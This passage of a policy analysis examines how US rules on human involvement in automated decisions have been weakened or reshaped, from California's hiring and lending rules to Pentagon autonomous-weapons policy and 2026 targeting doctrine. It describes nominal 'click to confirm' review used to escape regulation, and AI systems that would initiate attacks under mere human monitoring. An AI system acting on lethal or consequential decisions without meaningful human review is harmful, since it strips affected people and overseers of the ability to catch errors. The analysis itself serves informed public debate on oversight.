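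The agency's board approved the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

Agency staff predicted that, after the narrowing, 90% of the businesses initially required to comply would no longer have to, and that first-year costs to businesses would fall from $834 million to $143 million, the news site CalMatters reported in May 2025. These effects cannot all be attributed to the new test of human involvement, because the agency narrowed the rules in other ways at the same time. For example, Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* notes that businesses no longer have to comply merely because they profile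 consumers for behavioural advertising.

These revisions took no existing rights away from Californians, because the earlier versions were only proposals. The final rules gave people rights that the state's privacy regulations had not previously included. The agency softened its own proposal, which is less serious than softening a law in force, but an applicant whose loan officer relied mainly on a score still lacked the protection that the agency had first thought necessary.

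### The arguments in California

Business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom had warned that the earlier drafts would be expensive and could hold back innovation. These objections have some merit, especially for the 2023 version. Almost any office software "facilitates" human decisions, and a bank that had to offer an opt-out whenever an employee consulted a risk score would need a second procedure for people who refused to be scored. It is also unclear what applicants gain from a right to opt out if a competent employee already considers each case.

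An applicant refused mainly because of a wrong score could benefit from knowing that the score existed, whether or not a person looked at it. Under the final rules, a business with properly trained reviewers does not have to tell the applicant about its software, and the applicant has no opportunity to point out an error that the reviewer missed.

Critics also objected that the California Privacy Protection Agency had removed all references to artificial intelligence from the text. In its published replies to comments, the agency addressed a warning that companies might now claim exemption by calling their systems AI. It said it had removed the references to simplify implementation, and that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, whatever a company calls it. This seems right, and a company can avoid the definition much more easily by claiming that a person was involved.

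### The incentive to add a person

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review have advised businesses that they can use these technologies and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities" if there is enough human involvement. This is sound legal advice, and applicants benefit if the company actually hires trained reviewers and gives them time to read the files.

But nominal involvement takes far less time. If an employer's software recommends rejecting 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, spending ten minutes on each rejection takes about 317 hours, while spending five seconds to click "confirm" on each takes less than three. Merely clicking "confirm" doesn't meet California's test, but an employer that does so and describes it as the ten-minute review saves more than 300 hours. Rejected applicants are poorly placed to object, because an employer that claims human involvement doesn't send the notice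 that would have told them about the software.

A fixed threshold encourages other adjustments too. In New York, an employer that only has someone click to approve the score is still covered by the rule, because it still relies solely on the score. Adding an interview that officially counts as much as the score might take the employer outside the rule, since the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. The software could remain just as influential in practice, for example if interviewers see the score before they meet the candidate.

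Legislators could reduce this incentive by keeping some duties, such as notice, whether or not a person takes part in the decision, so that a company would gain less by claiming human involvement. But notices would then also go to people whose cases a human considered carefully, and applicants who constantly receive them may stop reading them. California exempted those decisions, which makes its rules cheaper to follow but leaves the agency to find the businesses that have wrongly exempted themselves.

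### Two White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the US government's rules for its own agencies through memoranda, which are not statutes. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures that agencies can follow. A new administration can replace them without a vote in Congress. Both memoranda discussed here state that they create no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue an agency just for ignoring one.

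In March 2024, President Biden's OMB director issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually called M-24-10. It required agencies to adopt a set of minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI concerned. On 3 April 2025, President Trump's OMB director rescinded it and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21.

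| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify decisions in which AI may not act without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe against significant harm | Required if a person cannot intervene immediately | Required "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
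| Notice of an adverse decision | Agencies must notify the person affected when use of AI results in one | Not among the minimum practices |
| Review and appeal | "Timely human consideration" and a possible remedy, "where practicable"; if no appeal is possible, another form of human oversight | "Timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Choosing a human instead | A convenient opt-out "in favor of a human alternative", where practicable | Not among the minimum practices; people can opt out of pilot programmes "when possible" |

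The clearest loss is the option to choose a human from the start. When the White House announced the 2024 memorandum, it gave the example of airline passengers who could decline face recognition at airport security without losing their place in the queue, according to DataGuidance. Agencies may still offer such a choice under the 2025 memorandum, but OMB no longer requires it. The remaining opt-out for pilot programmes does little to make up for this, because those programmes are exempt from the other minimum practices except where following them is practicable.

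The old opt-out was weaker than a general right to a human. It did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency.

The loss of the notice may matter as much. The 2025 memorandum keeps human review, but people who are refused a benefit have less reason to request a review if they do not know that AI was involved. The change from "where practicable" to "when appropriate" also gives agencies more freedom. An agency with enough staff would struggle to argue that a review is impracticable, but it could still decide that a review is inappropriate for a particular kind of case.

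It is harder to say which text is stricter on oversight. The 2024 version let agencies decide which decisions needed a person, whereas the 2025 version requires "suitable" oversight for every high-impact use. But it doesn't define "suitable", so an agency could consider occasional checks by a supervisor enough for thousands of decisions.

### Which federal uses are covered

Both memoranda apply their minimum practices when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a nominal reviewer does little to help an agency avoid those practices. An agency could still argue that the principal basis was an official's own assessment rather than the software's output.

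M-24-10 and M-25-21 both list sensitive uses of AI, such as deciding on benefits or assessing asylum seekers. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to affect rights or safety if the AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. In 2024, an agency whose software contributed one of several factors to an official's decision on a benefit claim had to apply the safeguards or document why the software did not meet the definition. Under the 2025 memo, the agency can conclude that the presumption does not apply.

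Removing a listed use from the safeguards has also become easier. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could do it, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another appropriate official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision on request. The agency must still publish a summary.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises that the memos kept chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories of AI uses, testing before deployment, impact assessments and opportunities for human intervention. This is accurate about how agencies govern AI, and it usefully corrects the idea that the new administration abolished the safeguards. But the change is substantial for people subject to decisions made with AI, because they lost the notice and the opt-out, the parts of M-24-10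 that reached them without their having to appeal.

The administration's reason was slow adoption of AI. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI use largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-21 instructs agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back responsible adoption. A separate human service for everyone who opts out costs money, but neither memorandum estimates how much or how many people would use it.

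A month before the change, a coalition led by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) had asked the administration to keep the 2024 safeguards. The coalition argued that President Trump had himself laid the groundwork for them in his first term, when he ordered agencies to use AI in ways that foster public trust and protect civil rights. M-25-21 still cites that order, but the order set out general principles and did not require an opt-out, so the administration could uphold it without keeping the opt-out.

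The deadline for the 2024 safeguards had passed only four months before Vought rescinded them, and agencies could request extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 then gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they had implemented the new safeguards. Some agencies may therefore never have offered people the choice of a human before OMB stopped requiring them to.

### Colorado's replacement law

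Colorado's legislature rewrote its AI law before the original took effect. The 2024 act covered AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. It let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review if technically feasible. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the act to drive companies away from the state. Governor Jared Polis had called for changes.

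On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which applies to automated technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision. An article in the National Law Review (2026) explains this as meaning that the tool plays a meaningful role in the decision. On that reading, a company cannot avoid the law merely by having a competent person make the final decision, although it can under California's rules.

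Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law as substantially narrower than the 2024 act, but lists human review among its main elements, along with notice and record-keeping. Most of the narrowing seems to concern companies' broader duties to manage the risks of their systems. If so, Colorado reduced those duties without clearly reducing access to a human reviewer.

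The original act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same date. Unless those rules or the courts define "materially influence" more precisely, companies in Colorado will have to judge for themselves how much influence is material.

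## US weapons policy and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American rule on autonomous weapons, like the White House memoranda for civilian agencies, is an internal policy that the executive can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The Defense Department issued it as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Some critics see the directive's wording as a retreat from the principle that a person decides on each use of lethal force. Defenders of the directive answer that the Pentagon never had such a rule. Which side is right depends on what the Pentagon had committed itself to before 2012, and whether anyone had to comply.

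### Human control before 2012

Weapons that choose their own targets are much older than the directive. In 1956 the Navy began developing a computer system to control the air defence of its task forces, and CNAS (2021) reports that the US military eventually deployed weapons that could carry out every step of an engagement on their own. One example is the Phalanx gun, which has defended Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls it but can switch it to automatic if more missiles approach than a human can track. Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, so he knows the text well and has some interest in defending it.

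The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a 2011 plan for drones, ground robots and uncrewed vessels, made a firmer commitment to human control. It distinguished four levels of autonomy, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous", and placed the armed drones of the time at the lowest level because a person decided both whether to use force and which target to hit. It said people would keep control of both decisions in unmanned systems for "the foreseeable future".

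This goes further than anything in the later directive, because it covers the choice of each individual target. But it did not apply to defensive weapons on crewed ships, such as Phalanx, which had used supervised autonomous modes for decades, as the planners acknowledged. The sentence on human control was also a forecast, in a roadmap whose stated goal was to set out a "common vision". It came with no approval procedure or penalty. The binding rule cited in the same paragraph was a 2006 directive that requires personnel to comply with the law of war.

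The planners envisioned "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in unmanned forces. In one scenario, set in the 2030s, a commander launches a drone whose rules of engagement allow it to operate autonomously, and the drone immediately shoots down a hostile unmanned aircraft. Staffing was part of the motive, since the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock. The planners also warned that autonomy could cause people to stop paying attention to decisions with lethal consequences.

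Critics can therefore cite the roadmap as evidence of what the department considered proper in 2011, but not as a rule that it later broke.

### The directive of 2012

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first directive on 21 November 2012. Its central requirement was that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "shall be designed" to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. To support that judgment, it required controls that trained operators could readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also required realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon could not complete an attack within the time its commander intended, it had to stop or seek further input from an operator.

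These design rules applied to every weapon the directive covered. It also created an extra review by senior officials, from which it exempted three classes of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. These include homing missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone also had to be designed not to choose new targets if it lost its communications link.
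- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons do not select humans as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by electronic jamming.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any weapon outside these classes before formal development and again before the military put it into service. They had to confirm five conditions the first time and six the second, including that the weapon allowed appropriate human judgment and had passed a legal review. When the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive all the conditions except the legal review.

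The directive therefore allowed an autonomous drone that hunts tanks, but only with six approvals from senior officials. It did not apply to cyber weapons or mines, so they needed none of these approvals. When the department kept the cyber exclusion in 2023, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems.

### The supposed ten-year moratorium

People outside the Pentagon disagreed about the directive from the start. Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), written six days after Carter signed the directive, interpreted it as a presumption that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) instead described it as allowing the department to develop or use only non-lethal fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived the policy. AFCEA,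 an association for military communications specialists, similarly described a "10-year moratorium" on lethal ones.

Gubrud's reading was closer to the directive's text. The ten years probably come from an expiry clause, under which the directive would lapse in November 2022 unless the department renewed it. That clause limited how long the policy would last, and did not forbid any weapon in the meantime. The exemption for non-lethal weapons only meant that they did not need the senior review. A lethal autonomous weapon could be approved through that review without a waiver.

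The Department of Defense removed the 2022 expiry date in May 2017, in a set of changes it described as administrative.

### What changed in January 2023

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the new version to changes in the department, changes in the world, and a rule that directives need periodic renewal. Horowitz adds that electronic warfare in Ukraine had shown how easily an enemy can disrupt remotely piloted weapons, and that many people in the Pentagon wrongly thought the old directive banned autonomous weapons.

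Removing the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023 did not change its meaning. The 2012 definition covered weapons that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", but "human" was redundant because the 2012 and 2023 glossaries both define an operator as "a person". The change from "shall be designed" to "will be designed" also appears to be cosmetic. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reports that a Pentagon official attributed it to a rule against using "shall" in the department's style guide.

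Other changes do have some effect:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also those defending drones and uncrewed vessels, and networked defences located elsewhere | Fewer reviews |
| "Specific target group" that an operator may select | No definition | A particular formation, such as one flotilla; "a particular model of tank" is too general | More weapons count as autonomous |
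| Changes to an approved weapon | No detailed test | New review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially | More reviews |
| Conditions for approval | 11 | 14 | Stricter review |
| Waiver | Three officials request it; it cannot cover legal review | Any one of four officials may request it; no exception for legal review | Easier waiver |
| Testing | Must "ensure" that weapons work as intended | Must provide "sufficient confidence" | Weaker wording |

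The wider exemptions from senior review are the clearest softening. The 2012 exemption covered supervised weapons that defended people aboard ships and bases against urgent or massed attacks, so a gun protecting an uncrewed vessel still needed review. Since 2023, supervised weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels have also been exempt, provided they select only equipment as targets. This exemption applies even when the attack is not urgent or massed. An operator must still be able to intervene, and Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defence against equipment may be legitimate.

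The new definition of a target group makes the policy stricter. Under the 2012 text, a developer could have argued that all tanks of one model were a "specific target group" and that an operator had therefore selected them. Under the new definition, if an operator sends a weapon against a formation of 12 tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft has found, they have selected a specific group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator sets it to attack any tank of a given model within 20 kilometres, the weapon selects the targets itself and does need review.

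In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on drones to be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. It dropped that clause in 2023, but the change probably matters less than it seems, because the department also limited the semi-autonomous exemption from review to weapons without any intended autonomous mode. A drone that switches to choosing its own targets when an enemy jams its radio therefore still needs review, unless another exemption applies. Developers no longer have an explicit duty to design against that behaviour, though they must still test for failures.

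The change to the waiver is also smaller than it looks. The deputy secretary can now waive the whole senior review, including its legal part. But another section of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to give every such weapon a legal review.

Several changes make approval harder. Officials must now check that a weapon stays within the intended area as well as the intended time, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as intended must "obtain" an operator's input before continuing, where the old text said "seek". Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate research, prototypes or experiments, but the 2023 definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use.

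Human Rights Watch objects that the department deleted several references to "control". The main example was "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning hackers or an enemy, and the new text still requires protection against interference by such parties. It also keeps the word in a requirement that matters more for human decisions, which is that operators of semi-autonomous weapons must retain control over selecting targets. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department removed "control" elsewhere because it had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that removing it was "cleaner".

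The group's criticism of the phrase "sufficient confidence" is fair as a reading of the text, although no test can ensure that a weapon never fails. Its objection to the new definition of an "unintended engagement" is weaker, because both the old and new definitions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage. Serious unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure near the intended target, would therefore still count, although the group argues that the new definition covers force against the wrong target but not this kind of harm.

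The 2023 revision softened the review in some places and tightened it in others, but it did not change the rule on what a human must be able to do.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Neither version defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes an August 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. According to the primer, the standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

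Flexibility is useful because weapons operate in different conditions. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and nobody else is likely to be in the line of fire. A robot tank in a town could meet soldiers, refugees and delivery vans on the same street. A single fixed rule for both might be so strict that it disables the ship's defences, or so loose that it lets the tank do almost anything.

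The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open how long before an attack a person may decide, how large an area the decision may cover, and how much the person must know about what is there. The directive requires an attack's duration and area to be consistent with the commander's intentions but sets no maximum for either. If a commander intends a weapon to search 500 square kilometres for two days, a search of that size and length meets this condition, although other rules, including the law of war, may still forbid the attack.

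Commentators disagree on whether the standard requires that a person be able to stop the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, says the standard means in practice that commanders and operators can intervene in a system and override it when necessary. Horowitz describes a hypothetical missile with AI targeting that an operator launches where communications are jammed. The missile looks for a target by itself, and nobody can override it after launch. He still considers the standard met, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator decided to fire.

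The glossary supports Horowitz, since it treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. But the 2023 directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. Probably no one could do that with Horowitz's missile. He would presumably answer that existing guided missiles have the same limitation.

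Horowitz applies the same reasoning to an uncrewed aircraft that a commander authorises to attack enemy bombers. If the aircraft destroyed eight bombers, a human-in-the-loop rule would have required eight approvals, but Horowitz considers the commander's single authorisation enough. He expects a robot tank to need much more human oversight, because the ground is a far more complicated environment than the air. That is sensible, but it is his judgment about the technology, and the directive contains no scale that would lead another official to the same conclusion.

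The British data protection regulator at least lists what a reviewer needs for involvement to be meaningful. The American directive has some comparable elements, such as training and understandable controls, but it does not require a person to consider each attack. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the department to define appropriate judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. In a law article, *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control instead.

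The standard also applies only to weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to an officer is outside the directive if it is not part of one, however much the officer relies on it. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, suggests that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than "killer drones".

### Why American diplomats preferred "judgment" to "control"

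Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and the talks continued into 2026. Many states and campaigners want a treaty based on meaningful human control. According to Horowitz, the United States has consistently opposed that phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. For example, a gunner who fires an artillery shell has judged the target lawful but cannot steer the shell or call it back.

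American officials also argued that automation can protect civilians. In a March 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, they said that automated identification and tracking of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce collateral damage. If that is right, requiring manual control could lead to more deaths in some situations. But this doesn't justify removing a person's veto over the target, because software can also help a weapon aim more accurately at something a human has chosen.

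Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference between judgment and control matters when circumstances change after launch. Suppose a bus full of civilians stops beside the target of Horowitz's missile. The operator may have exercised excellent judgment ten minutes earlier but can no longer act to prevent the harm. An operator can also have control without much judgment, for example by having a working stop button but no idea what the weapon is about to hit.

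The American objection is strongest against a version of meaningful human control that requires continuous supervision. A treaty could instead count strict limits on area, duration and type of target as control, and the artillery shell might then meet the standard. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", so much would depend on how the treaty defined it. The United States probably had a diplomatic reason for caution as well. Human Rights Watch and others propose to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control, and a government that used the phrase in its own policy would find it harder to oppose a treaty based on it.

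American officials have not always used the approved wording. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke publicly of a commitment to "meaningful human control" of the use of force.

### The dispute over a human-in-the-loop rule

Senior officers have said that US policy requires a person to approve lethal force. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that keeping a person in any decision to use lethal force against a human was well within current policy. The news outlet Breaking Defense reported this as an official requirement.

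In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen replied that Pelini was "simply wrong". Allen found no such requirement in the directive or in any other Pentagon policy. Horowitz agrees that there is none, except for nuclear weapons, and says the drafters deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive. By their account, the directive made autonomous weapons harder to approve, because they now needed two reviews on top of the ordinary process.

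Neither version of the directive requires a person to approve each attack, and such a requirement would make little sense given how the directive defines an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version strengthened the rules that bound the department by requiring special approval for some weapons that had previously needed only ordinary approval. As far as the earlier documents show, it did not permit any weapon that had been forbidden.

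The critics have a better case if they compare the Defense Department's stated intentions, which became less ambitious. In 2011 the department expected people to keep control over the choice of each individual target in unmanned systems, although this was never a rule. A year later it required only that weapons allow an appropriate level of human judgment, which might mean one decision by a commander for a whole mission. The lost-link clause of 2012 kept a small part of the earlier commitment, for semi-autonomous weapons on drones, but the department removed that clause in 2023.

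Campaigners have not been consistent, however, about what the directive originally required. In 2013, the review published by Stop Killer Robots credited the directive with recognising the need for a person "in the loop" in decisions to use lethal force. The directive never contained that requirement, so a reader who accepted the review's account would mistake Horowitz's 2025 explanation for a reversal.

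Officers' beliefs about the directive can matter as much as its text. Pelini, whose office set requirements for counter-drone weapons, thought the directive forbade a kind of autonomy that, as Allen points out, it allowed and even exempted from senior review. If developers kept a person in the process because they thought they had to, the mistaken belief had the same effect as a requirement for human decisions. Horowitz complains that such myths create "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomous weapons, and he wants officials to talk about human responsibility instead of humans in the loop. If they follow his advice, the military could build weapons that need fewer human decisions without any change to the directive. He would call this correcting an error, and he would be right as a matter of law, but it would still soften the requirement in practice.

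### Did anyone use the senior review?

Apparently nobody went through the senior review for at least the policy's first decade. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to a Breaking Defense report quoted by Human Rights Watch. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even tried to go through it. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed, before the 2023 update, that no part of the department had triggered the full process.

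Allen takes the fact that nobody applied as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the review is. Horowitz describes the review as a "simple checklist" of conditions that any weapon should be able to meet. If Horowitz is right, difficulty alone cannot explain the lack of applications. Some developers may have believed that autonomous weapons were banned, and others may have built only weapons in the exempt classes.

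Developers may also have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid the review. If so, the directive protected human decisions without requiring them, because a semi-autonomous weapon was easier to get approved. California's rules give employers the same kind of incentive to add a human reviewer, but a weapons developer cannot avoid the review by adding a routine click after the weapon has chosen, because the operator has to select the target or the specific group. The wider exemptions of 2023 weaken the incentive to keep a person selecting targets for defensive weapons, while the narrower definition of a target group strengthens it for offensive ones.

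The review has never taken place, so it is difficult to assess from outside. There is no example of a weapon that failed because it left too little room for human judgment, or of one that passed and showed what level is enough. Much also depends on who decides that a weapon is exempt. The 2023 directive calls for guidance requiring officials to document each exemption, which leaves a record for later inspection, but it does not require anyone to publish that record. A new working group can also advise the armed services if they ask.

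Less information is available about the period since then. At a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any particular weapon had been through the review. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them.

Congress has responded by requiring reports, but the laws that the primer describes do not include a human-in-the-loop rule for these weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act adds an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires the department to tell Congress whenever it waives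 the review. The committees should therefore learn of any waiver the deputy secretary grants, but these requirements do not guarantee that the public will be told.

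## The 2026 changes to US targeting doctrine and weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but many decisions about what to attack come earlier, when officers pick targets from intelligence reports, images and software recommendations. The US armed forces' joint targeting doctrine sets out the procedures for that work. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine without announcing it, and in June President Trump ordered an update of the directive.

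### What the targeting doctrine prescribes and what it foresees

The doctrine is not classified, but the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition. Bloomberg reviewed the April changes, and NDTV republished its report in June. According to the report, a new chapter on the future of targeting says today's systems have a human in the loop and that AI is expected to take over the first move. Other passages are more cautious, though some are more binding than others.

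| Passage in the doctrine | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| In current systems, "a human initiates actions" | Description of present practice |
| In future systems, "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" | Forecast |
| The speed of war and rivals' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems | Conditional forecast |
| The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" | Instruction, with no test for how much reliance is too much |
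| Commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use | Rule |
| AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" | Admission of a gap, which the doctrine doesn't fill |

Bloomberg reports nothing in the 2026 doctrine that would allow an officer to let software start an attack that previously needed a person, so on this evidence the doctrine has not yet softened a requirement for human decisions. It does change what the armed forces are told to expect. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems predicted that people would keep control over the use of force and the choice of targets for the foreseeable future, while the 2026 doctrine predicts that people will only monitor some systems.

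That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Suppose software proposes 200 targets in a day and an officer has time to examine 40. If a human has to initiate each attack, the other 160 wait unless the officer approves them unread. If the software initiates attacks while the officer monitors, those 160 go ahead unexamined. However, the quoted passage does not specify which "actions" the AI would initiate. They could include sending a drone to take a second look at a building, which few people would object to software starting.

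The doctrine's main argument for autonomy is speed. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, adds an argument about staffing. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, and the researchers think large numbers of such drones can be managed only with software. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

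It is less clear that a rival already uses weapons that operate without people. The CSIS paper first states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia is closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The doctrine's phrase "may require" seems about as strong as that evidence allows.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for a Pentagon project that uses AI. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the finding matters because monitoring would be the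 only human safeguard left in the systems the doctrine foresees.

### The Pentagon's reply

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes the present, so it is consistent with the new chapter, which describes the future. The official did not say which decisions are critical.

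Another official made a stronger claim to the news outlet NOTUS, citing Directive 3000.09 to say that people have stayed in the loop whenever the military has used autonomous functions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such sentence, and the Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot down missiles without an operator's approval.

When officials say a person is "in the loop," they may mean that someone switched the weapon on and is accountable for it. That is true of nearly every weapon, so the claim offers little reassurance. They may instead mean that a person approves each attack. That requirement would be stricter than any in the department's written policy, and the department could settle the matter by adding it to the directive.

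A human in the loop would not prevent every bad decision. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that outdated data had apparently labelled the school a military facility. If the Pentagon's description of its practice is right, a person approved that strike. Bloomberg found that several targeting experts hoped more automation would help in such cases, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a human to check. Software used this way would give the person better information without replacing them.

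### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. The accompanying contract policy is known as "any lawful use". AP reported that Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic it must allow any use of its models that the Pentagon deemed lawful.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition that gives Anthropic's account of the negotiations. The department began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

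The second of these limits was stricter than the government's policy. Directive 3000.09 lets the military field a lethal autonomous weapon once senior officials have approved it, while Anthropic's terms would have barred the use of Claude in such a weapon. A clause that permits any lawful use leaves any requirement for a human decision to the law, which does not require a person to approve each attack, and to a directive that the department can rewrite.

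If the Pentagon always kept a human in the loop, Anthropic's limit would have barely restricted it in the near term. The department's refusal to accept the limit suggests that it wants to keep full autonomy available, though it may instead have refused because it thinks a supplier should not be able to veto a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has partly conceded the point about suppliers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions and says the company sought exceptions only for broad areas of use. He also argues that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better technology could remove.

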